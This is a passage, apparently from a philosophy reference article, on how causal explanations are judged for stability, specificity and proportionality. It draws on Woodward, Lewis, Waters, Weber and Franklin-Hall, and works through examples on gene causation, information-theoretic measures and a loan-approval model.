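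Often there is no such measure. A steel barrier in front of the bottle would have stopped Suzy's rock, but we don't usually count that against the claim that her throw broke it. Woodward suggests that we treat adding something to a situation as a bigger departure than removing something, such as Billy's promise. Which changes matter also depends on the subject. Economists worry if a generalization fails when people get new information or relative costs change, but not if it would fail after people had brain surgery.

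For claims about genes, it matters a lot whether the dependence survives changes in social practices. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that mistreats red-haired children, whose IQ scores fall as a result. The genes for red hair pass the interventionist test as a cause of the low scores, but only while the mistreatment continues. By contrast, a mutation that leaves people with an abnormally small cortex causes severe intellectual disability however others treat them. Standard measures of heritability don't reflect this difference in stability.

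One might object that these weightings are subjective. Woodward answers that he is partly describing how people judge, and that their judgments may largely agree. He also suggests naming the specific change in background. People who disagree about whether a steel barrier is far-fetched can still agree that the bottle would survive behind one. Naming the change avoids the problem for any single background, but it doesn't objectively rank two claims that hold in partly different backgrounds, because someone still has to decide which backgrounds matter more.

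The philosopher Joshua Knobe, in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, argues that people don't decide this by probability alone. In his example, Samantha lives in a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin, and she never learns to read. Most people resist saying that the genes for her skin colour caused her illiteracy, even if they think a society without racism extremely improbable. On his account, the probability that someone thinks of a possibility x is roughly proportional to

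$$F(x)\,e^{V(x)/t}$$

where F(x) is how frequent the person believes x to be, V(x) is how good they think it would be, and t controls how much the values matter. Suppose the racist society has a frequency of 0.99 and a value of 0, the society without racism has a frequency of 0.01 and a value of 5, and t is 1. The weights are then 0.99 and about 1.48, so people think of the improbable society more often than the actual one. Woodward replied that values influence which changes we pay attention to, but that whether the relationship survives a given change doesn't depend on them.

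Judging which changes matter takes knowledge as well as values. Woodward requires an explanation to consider only changes that are serious possibilities, and Kowalenko, in *Manipulationism, Ceteris Paribus Laws, and the Bugbear of Background Knowledge*, objects that we can't identify these without background knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about borrowers can't say whether payments of 1,600 are far-fetched for a person who earns 2,400.

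### Breadth and guidance

Blanchard and colleagues argue that the word "stability" covers two different merits. One claim has more *breadth* than another if it holds in every background where the other holds, and also in some where the other fails. Suppose a gene inclines people to take risks. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" holds only for carriers who can afford it and have somewhere to do it. "The gene causes risk-taking" also holds for carriers who drive recklessly instead. The ratio claim is broader than the income claim in the same sense.

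A claim has more *guidance* if it includes more of the conditions it depends on. "High LDL cholesterol causes heart disease" has more guidance than "high cholesterol causes heart disease" because it specifies which kind of cholesterol a doctor should look for. The kind of cholesterol is then no longer a background condition on which the claim could fail. On this account, the LDL claim isn't broader than the other, because cholesterol causes the disease only when it is LDL.

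Breadth and guidance both help people act. Blood clots cause pulmonary embolisms whether the clots come from pregnancy, smoking or birth control pills, so a doctor who knows this can act on a clot without finding out where it came from. When a relationship has limits, guidance tells us where we can rely on it. Sometimes we have to give up one merit for the other. Imagine a treatment that usually cures patients with one variant of a gene. Among patients with another variant, it cures some and harms others, in ways too complicated for anyone to predict. "The treatment causes recovery" is broader, since it covers everyone the treatment cures. Restricting the claim to the first variant is safer. Which is more useful depends on whether we care more about missing cures or about doing harm.

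Guidance also helps to explain why scientists want to know mechanisms. Woodward argues that the intermediate steps often hold in a broader range of circumstances than the whole chain, as with clots and embolisms. Blanchard and colleagues reply that this doesn't fit signalling between nerve cells. The signalling chemicals practically never cross the gap between cells unless a cell has released them, so the later steps are hardly broader than the whole process. But scientists who know the steps can see how signalling might fail, for example when a drug already occupies the receptors on the receiving cell.

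We can make the income explanation of Ana's denial broader by replacing income with the ratio, or make it more useful as guidance by keeping income and adding that 3,600 would be enough only if her payments were no higher than 1,440 and she had missed fewer than three. From either version, Ana could tell that an income of 3,600 won't be enough if the job that pays it also forces her to take on a car loan of 300 a month.

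### Stability and explanation robustness

Machine learning researchers often use "stability" differently, to mean that an explanation method gives similar answers for similar inputs or on repeated runs. "Explanation robustness" is a less confusing name for this. For example, some tools estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which features could be added, because even ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders. Two runs can then give different numbers for the same applicant even though the model has not changed.

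Ana's denial shows that an explanation can have either robustness or stability without the other. A tool might test whether each denied applicant would have passed with 1.5 times the income. It would always report "2,400 rather than 3,600" for Ana, and "2,410 rather than 3,615" for someone who earns 2,410 and pays 1,205. These answers are very robust, but the dependence on income that they report is unstable, because it disappears if the payment is 800 or 1,600.

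Another tool uses a randomly chosen passing ratio as the contrast value. On one run it reports "0.50 rather than 0.33", and on the next "0.50 rather than 0.08". Its answers aren't robust, but each describes a dependence that holds whatever Ana's payments are.

Perfect robustness wouldn't be desirable for this model. Applicants with ratios of 0.39 and 0.41 have almost the same inputs but get opposite decisions, so an accurate method has to explain them differently. Running a tool again on the same applicant tests only the tool, so to test stability we have to change the payments and the missed payments and check each time whether the same contrast still changes the model's decision.

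## Specificity: fine control, and one cause for one effect

For Woodward, a cause is specific to the extent that changing it gives fine control over the effect. A radio's tuning dial is a more specific cause of what a listener hears than the on/off switch, because the dial lets the listener choose among many stations and the switch only between sound and silence. A cause can be very stable without being specific, as with a switch that works in every room and in any weather.

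Woodward discusses another sense of "specificity", the ideal that one kind of cause has one kind of effect. Ferreira Ruiz (2021), in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, uses smoking as an example that doesn't meet this ideal. Smoking causes heart disease as well as lung cancer, and asbestos also causes lung cancer. A cause can meet the ideal without giving fine control. For example, if a switch controls only one lamp and nothing else controls that lamp, one cause has one effect, but the switch can only turn the lamp on or off.

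How many causes and effects we count depends on how we describe them. If the effect is "damage to health", smoking has only one effect. In the loan model, a high debt ratio and missed payments are two causes of denial, or one if we merge them into the condition "high debt ratio or missed payments". Having only one effect isn't always an advantage. A campaign against smoking does more good because smoking causes several diseases.

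"Specificity" has other meanings in statistics and law. The specificity of a statistical test is the share of actual negatives it classifies correctly. If a model for predicting defaults clears 90 of every 100 people who would have repaid, its specificity is 90 percent. American credit law entitles rejected applicants to "specific reasons", meaning reasons detailed enough to show them what counted against them. "Your debts are too high for your income" can be a specific reason in this sense, even though it describes a switch rather than fine control.

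### From influence to fine control

The idea of fine control comes from David Lewis, who used it to define causation itself in *Causation as Influence* (2000). Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle. But if she had thrown slightly earlier or harder, the bottle would have shattered earlier or in a different way, whereas a slight change in Billy's throw would have made no difference. Lewis called this pattern influence. One event influences another when there is a range of slightly different ways the first could have happened, at least some of which would have changed when or how the second happened.

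Most philosophers think influence fails as a definition of causation. Woodward uses it to compare things that we already know to be causes, and he drops Lewis's restriction to small changes. On his account, a cause gives fine control over an effect to the extent that

- both the cause and the effect have many possible values;
- each value of the cause always, or nearly always, produces the same value of the effect;
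- few values of the cause share the same effect;
- some value of the cause can produce each value of the effect, or most of them.

Ferreira Ruiz argues that this idea combines two independent properties. *Repertoire* is the number of values available, and *connectedness* is how closely the values of the cause match those of the effect. Suppose a car radio has a dial with 20 positions, each of which picks up a different music station. A radio with four positions, in a village that receives four stations, has the same connectedness but a smaller repertoire. Now suppose 12 of the first radio's stations broadcast the same Genesis programme and three others broadcast the same country music. Its dial still has 20 positions but picks up only seven different programmes, so its connectedness is worse.

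An on/off switch has the smallest possible repertoire but perfect connectedness. Philosophers usually treat it as the least specific kind of cause, so they must be giving more weight to repertoire. Ferreira Ruiz thinks we can compare two causes that differ in only one of these properties. If one cause has a larger repertoire and the other has greater connectedness, there may be no answer to which is more specific.

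### DNA and the enzyme that copies it

Philosophers of biology took up specificity because of a dispute about genes. To make a protein, a cell uses an enzyme, RNA polymerase, to copy a stretch of DNA into RNA, then uses the RNA as a template to link amino acids into a chain. The protein depends on both the enzyme and the DNA, so both are causes. Critics of gene-centred biology conclude that genes do not differ in principle from the many other causes of an organism's development, a view known as causal parity.

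One reply is that DNA gives finer control than the enzyme over which RNA the cell makes. Changing the DNA sequence changes the RNA sequence, and often the protein, whereas changing the amount of the enzyme changes how fast the cell makes the same RNA.

*Causal control and genetic causation* (Stegmann 2014) shows that the difference exists even for a single letter, in the similar process by which a cell duplicates its DNA. An A in the old strand puts a T in the new one and vice versa, and G and C pair in the same way. The enzyme that assembles the new strand is either present or absent. Without it no letter is added, and with it the next letter could be any of the four, depending on the letter in the old strand.

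Stegmann adds a difference that fine control doesn't capture. In a music box, each note depends on its own peg and not on the note before it. In an electric bell, each step causes the next: pressing the button closes a circuit, which lets a current flow. Every link in both devices could be equally specific, but only the music box has something outside the sequence that controls each step. The old strand of DNA controls each step as the pegs do, but the enzyme doesn't.

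### Are genes special?

Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, takes up John Stuart Mill's puzzle about what, apart from our interests, could justify calling one factor the cause and the rest background conditions. Waters answers that some causes actually vary within a population and account for the actual differences in the effect. Every house fire needs oxygen, but all houses contain oxygen, so it doesn't account for why some burn and others don't. In bacteria, the DNA sequence varies from gene to gene, while the machinery that makes the proteins stays much the same, so the sequence accounts for the differences between proteins. In animals and plants, cells can cut sections out of an RNA copy of a gene in several ways, a process called alternative splicing. Because splicing varies too, Waters adds that DNA is the more specific of the causes that vary.

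Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, agrees that genes are special but argues that neither actual variation nor fine control shows it. He objects to Waters that DNA and RNA seem to play their usual role even where nothing varies. For example, reticulocytes, the cells that turn into red blood cells, make only haemoglobin. Similarly, in the experiment that opened the way to deciphering the genetic code, Heinrich Matthaei and Marshall Nirenberg gave a cell extract an artificial RNA made of a single repeated letter. Waters could reply that if all cells were like reticulocytes, nobody would think genes special. But Weber still finds it natural to describe the RNA's role in these cases in the usual way.

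Weber objects to Woodward's criterion using the example of transfer RNAs, molecules that each carry one kind of amino acid and attach it wherever a particular three-letter word occurs in the RNA. If someone kept exchanging these molecules for ones that paired words with different amino acids, the same RNA could produce any protein of the same length. Transfer RNAs therefore give about as much fine control as genes do, although biologists regard them as part of the machinery. They hardly vary among living things, so combining Woodward's criterion with Waters's would exclude them, but reticulocytes would then be a problem again.

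Weber's solution is to count only *biologically normal* interventions, which are changes that natural processes such as mutation could bring about and that the organism would survive. A cell can usually survive a change in one gene, but a change in its transfer RNAs would also alter its other proteins and kill it. Weber also rules out changing only the molecules that help make one particular protein and then removing them, because he argues that this would never happen naturally. Once such changes are excluded, DNA and the RNA that carries its sequence are by far the most specific causes left.

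Weber defends the restriction with an example from Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe. A student who stayed up drinking and failed a test wouldn't have failed if she had not stayed up drinking, or if a lion had eaten the teacher, but only the first possibility is worth considering. As with stability, someone has to decide which possibilities are serious. Weber's choice is reasonable for biologists who want to know how organisms stay alive, but an engineer who wants to redesign the genetic code would have reason to count changes in transfer RNA.

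Others doubt that specificity can settle the dispute. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, accepts that researchers may have good reasons to concentrate on genes, but denies that Waters has refuted causal parity. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring causal specificity*, found that splicing can be nearly as specific as DNA, whereas Weber, using the same measure, found DNA far more specific. According to Ferreira Ruiz, they disagree because they consider different ranges of variation. *Causal selection in context* (2023) suggests that the success of genetics helps to explain why philosophers came to value specificity. If so, genes' high specificity is only weak evidence that specificity is the right standard.

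### Causes that permit and causes that instruct

Biologists who study development distinguish *permissive* causes from *instructive* ones. A single protein can trigger the growth of a whole body part, but it is only a permissive cause, because the instructions for building the part are already in the cells. Woodward suggested that instructive causes are the more specific ones. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, tested this on a simple model of development and concluded that we have to analyse how two causes interact as well as compare how specific they are. One critic objected that Calcott had relied on only one part of Woodward's notion of specificity, and Calcott has since defended the analysis.

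Adding credit limits to the loan model shows why the interaction matters. Suppose the bank gives every approved applicant a limit of five times the monthly income left after debt payments. In the first two columns of the table, the applicant pays 1,200 a month on debts and has one missed payment, and only income changes. The last two columns are for Ben, who earns 3,600 and has the same debt payments, and only his missed payments change.

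| Income | Credit limit | Ben's missed payments | Ben's credit limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | none (denial) | 0 | 12,000 |
| 2,800 | none (denial) | 1 | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 3,600 | 12,000 | 3 | none (denial) |
| 4,000 | 14,000 | 4 | none (denial) |

Income is an instructive cause of the credit limit because, from 3,000 upwards, every extra 100 adds 500 to the limit. Missed payments are a permissive cause. They act as a switch that also determines whether income has any effect, since nobody with three missed payments gets credit, whatever they earn.

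### Specificity depends on the outcome

Income gives fine control over the limit but not over the decision to approve or deny. Incomes of 3,000, 3,600 and 4,000 lead to three different limits but the same decision. When an outcome has only two values, no cause can give fine control over it, however many values the cause has.

For Ana, who earns 2,400, even the credit limit doesn't respond to small changes in income. Earning 100 or 400 more would still leave her with no credit. If we followed Lewis and considered only small changes, her income would have no influence on the outcome, although raising it to 3,000 would get her a limit of 9,000.

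Ross, in *Causal Explanation in Biology*, recommends specifying the outcome and what it is being contrasted with before looking for causes. The reason some fruit flies have brick-red eyes rather than white ones may differ from the reason their eyes are brick-red rather than scarlet. Ross lists speed, strength and stability as standards for a good explanatory cause. The list omits specificity, though Ross doesn't claim it is complete. Exposure to a virus explains why someone has measles, and a lack of vitamin C explains why someone has scurvy. Both are good explanations even though the outcome has only two values, having the disease or not having it.

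The outcome also affects how we should merge variables. Approval depended only on the ratio of debt payments to income, but the limit depends on the difference between them. An applicant who earns 3,000 and pays 1,200 gets a limit of 9,000, while one who earns 5,000 and pays 2,000 gets 15,000, although both have a ratio of 0.40. The difference alone doesn't settle approval, because someone who earns 4,000 and pays 2,200 has 1,800 left over, the same as the first applicant, but the model denies the application because the ratio is 0.55.

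### When specificity and proportionality conflict

Ben has missed one payment and has a credit limit of 12,000. He would have no credit if he had missed three payments, and a different limit if he had a different income. Woodward's original principle of proportionality, (P), counts against an explanation that draws distinctions with no bearing on the effect. Saying that Ben missed fewer than three payments, rather than three or more, draws no such distinctions. Citing his exact income does, since incomes of 2,400 and 2,800 both lead to denial. So (P) favours citing the missed payments, while specificity strongly favours citing income. Woodward's revised principle, (P\*), also favours income here, because income accounts for more of the ways Ben's limit could have been different. We can cite income and still satisfy (P), without losing any control over the limit, by treating all incomes below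 3,000 as a single value.

Ana's denial is a harder case. "Her ratio was above 0.40" is a proportional explanation, but it has the smallest repertoire a causal relation can have. We could get finer control only by explaining a different outcome, such as why she got no credit rather than 9,000, 12,000 or 14,000. That explanation could help her decide how much more to earn, but it adds nothing if she only wants to know why the bank turned her down.

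## Measuring the three criteria in bits

Words such as "fine", "few" and "nearly always" are enough to rank a radio dial above a switch, but they don't settle closer comparisons. Several philosophers have therefore tried to measure specificity, proportionality and stability with information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that dates from Claude Shannon's work in 1948. Their measures make some comparisons exact, but they also require us to choose a probability for each value of the cause, which the verbal definitions don't.

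### Entropy and mutual information

One bit is what we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The entropy of a variable X is the number of bits we learn, on average, by finding out its value:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because we can usually guess the result. A variable with four equally likely values has 2 bits, and one with ten equally likely values has 3.32.

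Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells us, on average, about another. To find it, we take the entropy of the effect E and subtract the entropy that remains, on average, once we know the cause C:

$$I(C;E) = H(E) - H(E \mid C)$$

Mutual information is symmetrical, so a barometer's needle tells us as much about the coming storm as the storm tells us about the needle. It therefore can't distinguish causes from effects, or from mere correlates. Griffiths and colleagues solve this by using the probabilities that result from interventions on the cause. Their measure of specificity is

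$$I(\hat C;E) = H(E) - H(E \mid \hat C)$$

where the hat means that an intervention sets C. The barometer now scores zero, since moving the needle by hand tells us nothing about the weather. Intervening on an effect likewise tells us nothing about its cause. The idea has also reached machine learning, where, as Simoes (2024) reports, researchers have defined a "causal entropy" and a "causal information gain" to help interpret models.

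Applied to the radios from the discussion of fine control, with every dial position equally likely, the formula gives these results:

| Radio | Specificity in bits |
|---|---|
| on/off switch | 1.00 |
| 4 positions, 4 different stations | 2.00 |
| 20 positions, 20 different stations | 4.32 |
| 20 positions, 7 different programmes | 1.93 |

The last radio, with 12 stations broadcasting Genesis and three broadcasting the same country music, has a much larger repertoire than the four-station radio but much worse connectedness. It is very slightly less specific by the formula. Ferreira Ruiz thought that such pairs might have no right order. The formula orders them only because it trades repertoire against connectedness at a fixed rate, and someone who cares more about one than the other needn't accept that rate.

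### Ten shades

Suppose a trainer shows Sophie one of ten equally likely shades, five of which are red, and she pecks only at the red ones. Before we know the shade, pecking and not pecking are equally likely, so the effect has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the shade removes all of this uncertainty, and so does knowing only whether the target is red. Both variables therefore carry 1 bit about pecking, the most that any variable could carry.

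"Scarlet or not scarlet" does much worse. One time in ten, the target is scarlet and she pecks. The other nine times, it is one of the nine other shades, four of which are red, so we are still almost completely unsure whether she will peck, with 0.99 bits of entropy left. The average remaining entropy is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89 bits, so the variable carries about 0.11 bits.

The ten shades and "red" tie, so we need another quantity to prefer "red". One candidate is the share of the cause's entropy that is information about the effect. The ten shades have an entropy of 3.32 bits, of which 1 bit is information about pecking, so the share is 0.30. For "red or not red", the share is 1.

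Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, divide instead by the joint entropy, which is our uncertainty about cause and effect taken together:

$$\text{PROP} = \frac{I(\hat C;E)}{H(\hat C,E)} = 1 - \frac{H(E \mid \hat C) + H(\hat C \mid E)}{H(\hat C,E)}$$

The right-hand side connects the measure to Woodward's original principle (P). H(E | Ĉ) is the uncertainty about the effect that remains once we know the cause, which corresponds to clause (a). H(Ĉ | E) is the uncertainty about the cause that remains once we know the effect. It is high when the cause variable draws distinctions that make no difference to the effect, which clause (b) forbids. PROP is 1 when the values of cause and effect match one to one.

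| Cause variable | Its own entropy | Bits about pecking | Share of its entropy | PROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten shades | 3.32 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| red, not red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| scarlet, not scarlet | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| scarlet, cyan (equally likely) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Arnaud Pocheville, Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz had made a similar proposal in 2017. As Gebharter and Eronen summarise it, the most proportional cause has the largest I(Ĉ;E) and the smallest H(Ĉ | E). For the ten shades, H(Ĉ | E) is 2.32 bits, because a peck leaves five shades possible. For "red" it is zero, so this proposal also favours "red".

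In the bottom row of the table, Franklin-Hall's "scarlet or cyan" scores the same as "red or not red" on every measure, although it leaves out eight of the ten shades. These formulas all measure how well the listed values of a variable match the outcomes, so exhaustivity has to be a separate requirement.

If only two of the ten shades were red, "red or not red" would even carry less information than "scarlet or cyan". It would carry 0.72 bits, because we could usually guess that Sophie wouldn't peck, while "scarlet or cyan", with the two still equally likely, would carry 1 bit.

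### Two quantities or three

Bourrat's *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* notes that earlier measures mostly captured only one of the two senses of specificity. Mutual information measures fine control. Bourrat proposed H(E | Ĉ) + H(Ĉ | E), the sum in the numerator above, to measure how close a causal relation comes to matching each cause value with one effect value and vice versa. Gebharter and Eronen use the same sum to measure proportionality, and conclude that it measures both proportionality and one-to-one specificity. That is reasonable for (P), which comes close to requiring one-to-one matching.

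Woodward's later principle, (P\*), doesn't rule out superfluous distinctions. Gebharter and Eronen argue that it requires only that we choose the cause that gives the most information about the effect, so it amounts to specificity. They measure this with I(Ĉ;E) divided by the entropy of the effect, which ranks rival descriptions of a cause in the same order as I(Ĉ;E) if the effect's entropy stays the same. This explains why the ten shades and "red" tie under (P\*). It also explains a tie in an example from *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, between a two-position light switch and a ten-position dial that turns the light on in five positions.

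Merging a cause's states can make it more proportional, as measured by PROP, while reducing its information about the effect, as one of Gebharter and Eronen's examples shows. A cause has four equally likely fine states, which produce an effect with probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. A coarse variable merges the first two states and the last two. Merging the first two loses a difference that matters to the effect, so the information about the effect falls from 0.19 to 0.16 bits. But the coarse variable also has much less entropy, so its PROP rises from 0.07 to 0.09.

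Coarsening a variable can preserve its information about the outcome but never increase it, provided that the coarse variable affects the outcome only through the fine one and we use the same probabilities for both. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that psychological explanations can at best equal the neural explanations beneath them, setting aside practical matters such as ease of calculation. Their conclusion follows if the best explanation is the one that answers the most questions about how things could have gone differently. Someone who thinks that irrelevant detail makes an explanation worse, as (P) implies, would reject that premise.

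### Stability in bits

To measure stability, we need a third variable, B, for the background. One approach is to average the information that the cause carries about the effect in each background, which gives I(Ĉ;E | B). Suppose Ana's monthly debt payments are the background and are equally likely to be 800, 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 or 1,600, and her income is equally likely to be 2,400 or 3,600. Income carries 1 bit about the decision at the three middle amounts and nothing at 800 or 1,600, so the average is 0.6 bits. The ratio, 0.50 or 0.33, carries 1 bit at all five amounts.

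This average can be misleading. For example, a staircase light may have a switch at each end. The bottom switch controls the light perfectly whatever the position of the top one, so it always carries 1 bit. But "down" means on in one case and off in the other, so a visitor who can't see the top switch learns nothing about the light from the bottom one. We should therefore also calculate the information without fixing the background. The information then drops from 1 bit to 0 for the staircase switch and from 0.6 to 0.28 for Ana's income, but stays at 1 for her ratio.

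Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression*, treat proportionality and stability as two cases of the same thing. Replacing a detailed causal claim with a simpler one may lose information about the effect. If we simplify by coarsening the cause, a small loss means that the simpler claim is proportional, and if we simplify by leaving out a background condition, a small loss means that it is stable. The loss is the difference between two sums, one for the detailed claim and one for the simple one, each of the form

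$$\sum_c q(do(c)) \sum_e p(e)\,\log_2 \frac{p(e)}{p(e \mid do(c))}$$

where q is the probability of each intervention and, for the detailed claim about stability, c covers the background as well as the cause.

Kinney and Lombrozo's formula resembles mutual information, but mutual information weights each outcome by its probability under the intervention and inverts the fraction. One of their examples is a fictional mushroom that grows a bumpy stem with probability 0.98 in high-mineral soil with salty water, 0.70 in the same soil with fresh water, and 0.01 in any other soil. If all four combinations are equally likely, leaving out the water loses 0.31 by their formula but only 0.06 bits of mutual information. Their formula also divides by zero if an intervention makes some outcome impossible, as painting the target green does for Sophie, so we have to use mutual information for the loan model.

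On that basis, income and payments together carry 1 bit of information about Ana's decision. Income alone carries 0.28 bits, so leaving out the payments loses 0.72 bits. Using only the ratio loses no information.

A loss doesn't always mean the relationship is unstable, though. Suppose the bank adds 500 to the credit limits of its longest-standing customers. Leaving out how long someone has been a customer loses information about their limit, but an extra 100 of income still raises the limit by 500 for every customer. Only 0.32 of Ana's 0.72 bits comes from how her payments change the effect of her income. The other 0.40 is information her payments carry about the decision by themselves.

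### Which probabilities?

Griffiths and colleagues show that the specificity of a cause isn't well defined until we assign probabilities to its values, which the causal relationship doesn't supply. Sophie pecks only at red targets, but how often she is shown one depends on her trainer. If nine targets in ten are red, "red or not red" carries 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if half are red, though Sophie responds to color in the same way. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* notes that the usual formal models of causation don't define the probability of an intervention, so we have to add a variable representing the choice of intervention.

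We could use the *actual* probabilities, as Gebharter and Eronen do. These suit Waters's question about which causes account for the differences we find in a population, but they don't reliably show what would happen if we did something new. Suppose that the trainer owns only one red paint, scarlet, and uses it for half the targets. Then "scarlet or not" carries 1 bit and has a perfect PROP of 1, just like "red or not". The claim that any colour but scarlet would leave Sophie still is false, but PROP does not reflect this because the other shades of red have a probability of zero.

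Making all values equally likely avoids this, but we have to choose which values to count. With ten equally likely shades, "scarlet or not" carries 0.11 bits. If "scarlet" and "not scarlet" are equally likely, it carries 0.36 bits. The figures would be different again if we took the shades from a paint catalogue with fifty reds and ten blues.

Finally, we could choose the probabilities that *maximise* the information, which tells us how much control the cause could give in the best case. "Scarlet or not" then carries 0.37 bits, if the other nine shades remain equally likely whenever the shade is not scarlet. Maximising seems a sensible way to compare how much two causes could do. It does not work for penalising superfluous detail, because we can choose probabilities that hide the detail. If the trainer uses scarlet half the time, cyan half the time and the other eight shades never, the ten-valued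 shade variable has an entropy of 1 bit, carries 1 bit about pecking, and looks perfectly proportional.

None of the three is obviously right for a single event. For example, the share of the bank's applicants who earn 3,600 doesn't affect what the model would have output for Ana at that income.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel's *effective information* is mutual information with every intervention equally likely. Hoel uses it to argue that a coarse description of a system can have more causal power than a fine one, which seems to contradict the rule that coarsening never adds information. For example, suppose that only one of the ten shades is red. If all ten are equally likely, the shade carries 0.47 bits about pecking. If "red" and "not red" are equally likely, the coarse variable carries 1 bit. Critics reply that the gain comes from raising the probability of a red target from one in ten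 to one in two. If the red shade also has a probability of one half in the fine description, that description carries 1 bit too.

### Doing without probabilities for the cause

When cause and effect have only two values each, Woodward recommends choosing the cause variable that maximises a quantity which, as *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* explains it, shows how informative interventions on the cause are about the effect. The simplest such quantity is the difference between the effect's probabilities under the two interventions:

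$$|\,p(e \mid do(c)) - p(e \mid do(\text{not-}c))\,|$$

This is 1 for "red or not", however often targets are red. For "scarlet or not" it is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56, but the 4/9 again assumes that the trainer picks evenly among the other nine shades. If the trainer always replaces scarlet with crimson, the difference is 0, and if the replacement is always cyan, it is 1. The instruction "make the target not scarlet" is ambiguous, so its effect depends on which shade replaces scarlet.

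*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* treats this ambiguity as the central problem. Its rule is to choose the coarsest variable whose values all have determinate effects, and this also covers causes that only make their effects more or less probable. Suppose Sophie pecks at red targets with probability 0.9 and at others with probability 0.05. The rule then selects the variable with the values "red" and "not red", because each value fixes a single probability of pecking, and anything coarser would mix 0.9 with 0.05.

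The account also implies that "scarlet or cyan" isn't proportional. Scarlet is a kind of red and cyan a kind of not-red, so "red or not red" counts as a coarsening of "scarlet or cyan" even though it covers more colours, and this coarser variable still gives one definite probability for each value. No formula in bits gave this result, and the account doesn't need probabilities for the trainer's choices to reach it.

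The account does require a bottom level of description, such as exact hue, at which every state has one definite effect. The paper grants that the choice of this level may be partly conventional. The account also requires every way of bringing about a coarse state to have the same effect, so an average over different effects isn't enough. In an example adapted from Shapiro and Sober, half the ways of realising each of two coarse states give the effect a probability of 0.3, and the other half give it 0.9. If both halves are equally likely, the effect has a probability of 0.6 under each coarse state, and switching between them seems to do nothing. The coarse variable carries 0 bits about the effect, while the fine one carries 0.30. The paper replies that this shows only that one way of intervening makes no difference, since someone who picked out the 0.9 cases would see a change.

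Gebharter and Eronen doubt that exact sameness is common outside philosophers' examples. If one neural state leads to a thought with probability 0.70 and another realising the same belief does so with probability 0.69, the belief no longer has a single definite effect. They expect such small differences throughout the brain. The same problem would arise if Sophie pecked at crimson with probability 0.89 and at the other reds with probability 0.90. A proportional cause variable would then have to separate crimson from the other reds, even though, with ten equally likely shades, ignoring the difference loses less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

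## The objection that the criteria favour descriptions that are too broad

A criterion that separates crimson from the other reds over a difference of 0.01 makes causes too narrow. In her 2016 article, Franklin-Hall argues that the criteria also have the opposite problem, because proportionality, even combined with exhaustivity and stability, favours explanations so broad that they are almost uninformative.

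She argues against the claim that interventionism can show why an explanation that cites anger or interest rates is sometimes better in itself, not just easier to use, than one that cites particles. For each proposed criterion, she constructs a variable that satisfies it but that no scientist would ever use. She thinks this keeps working because interventionists count anything with two values as a variable.

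### A detailed variable that always passes

Franklin-Hall's "scarlet or cyan" satisfies principle (P) as well as "red or not red" does, and we can construct a similar variable for other events. One value is whatever happened just before the event, described as minutely as we like. The other is any equally minute state of affairs in which the event wouldn't have happened. Such a state must exist, or the event would have no interventionist explanation. In another version of the example, a pigeon pecks when someone puts 20 grams or more on its back. "30 grams rather than 10" satisfies (P) as easily as "at least 20 grams rather than less". Ana's whole application, described to the cent, also satisfies (P) if we contrast it with one particular application that the model approves.

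Franklin-Hall suspects that defenders of (P) missed this because they completed the "scarlet" explanation with contrasts that fail immediately, either "not scarlet" or every other shade separately. Her argument is sound against (P) as written, and the replies below all add something to the principle.

### From "red" to every possible cause

Exhaustivity is the obvious addition, since "scarlet or cyan" leaves out most colours. But Franklin-Hall doesn't confine exhaustivity to colours. On her formulation, the cause variable must cover every circumstance that could have brought about the event or its absence. Suppose that Sophie would also have pecked if someone had fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum with an electrode. Then we can explain her pecking by saying that there was

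- a red target rather than a target of another colour; or
- a red target, food, tickling or electrical stimulation rather than none of these.

Both explanations satisfy (P). The either-or explanation covers more possibilities, so exhaustivity prefers it, just as it preferred "red" to "scarlet or cyan".

The supposition about Sophie isn't contrived, because nearly every event could have come about in several ways. A vase can be broken by a bat or by dynamite, for example. Scientists also don't explain events in the way the criteria recommend in such cases. If rabbits are scarce because foxes multiplied last season, an ecologist cites the increase in foxes. According to the criteria, she should instead say that either foxes multiplied or there was a flood, hunting, rabbit influenza or an earthquake. Franklin-Hall says that explanations at such a high level suffer from "explanatory hypoxia".

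Franklin-Hall considers several ways out. We could contrast "a red target" with "no red target", which covers everything. But Sophie also pecks when someone stimulates her cerebellum in an empty cage, where there is no red target, so this variable misleads in the same way as "scarlet or not scarlet". We could also keep "red or not red" as the cause and add separate variables for food, tickling and stimulation to make the whole network exhaustive. Franklin-Hall replies that a network with "scarlet or cyan" as the actual cause could then be just as complete, so we would lose the reason to prefer "red". Finally, we could count only some possibilities as relevant. She leaves this option open but thinks it would be hard to do in a principled way.

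### Stability as a brake

If exhaustivity favours ever broader causes, stability may count against them. Red targets make Sophie peck only if there is light and the nerves from her eyes are intact. Food may need moving air to carry its smell. The either-or claim depends on all of these conditions, so it can fail under more changes of background than the claim about red can. Balancing exhaustivity against stability might therefore favour causes of intermediate breadth, which scientists usually work with.

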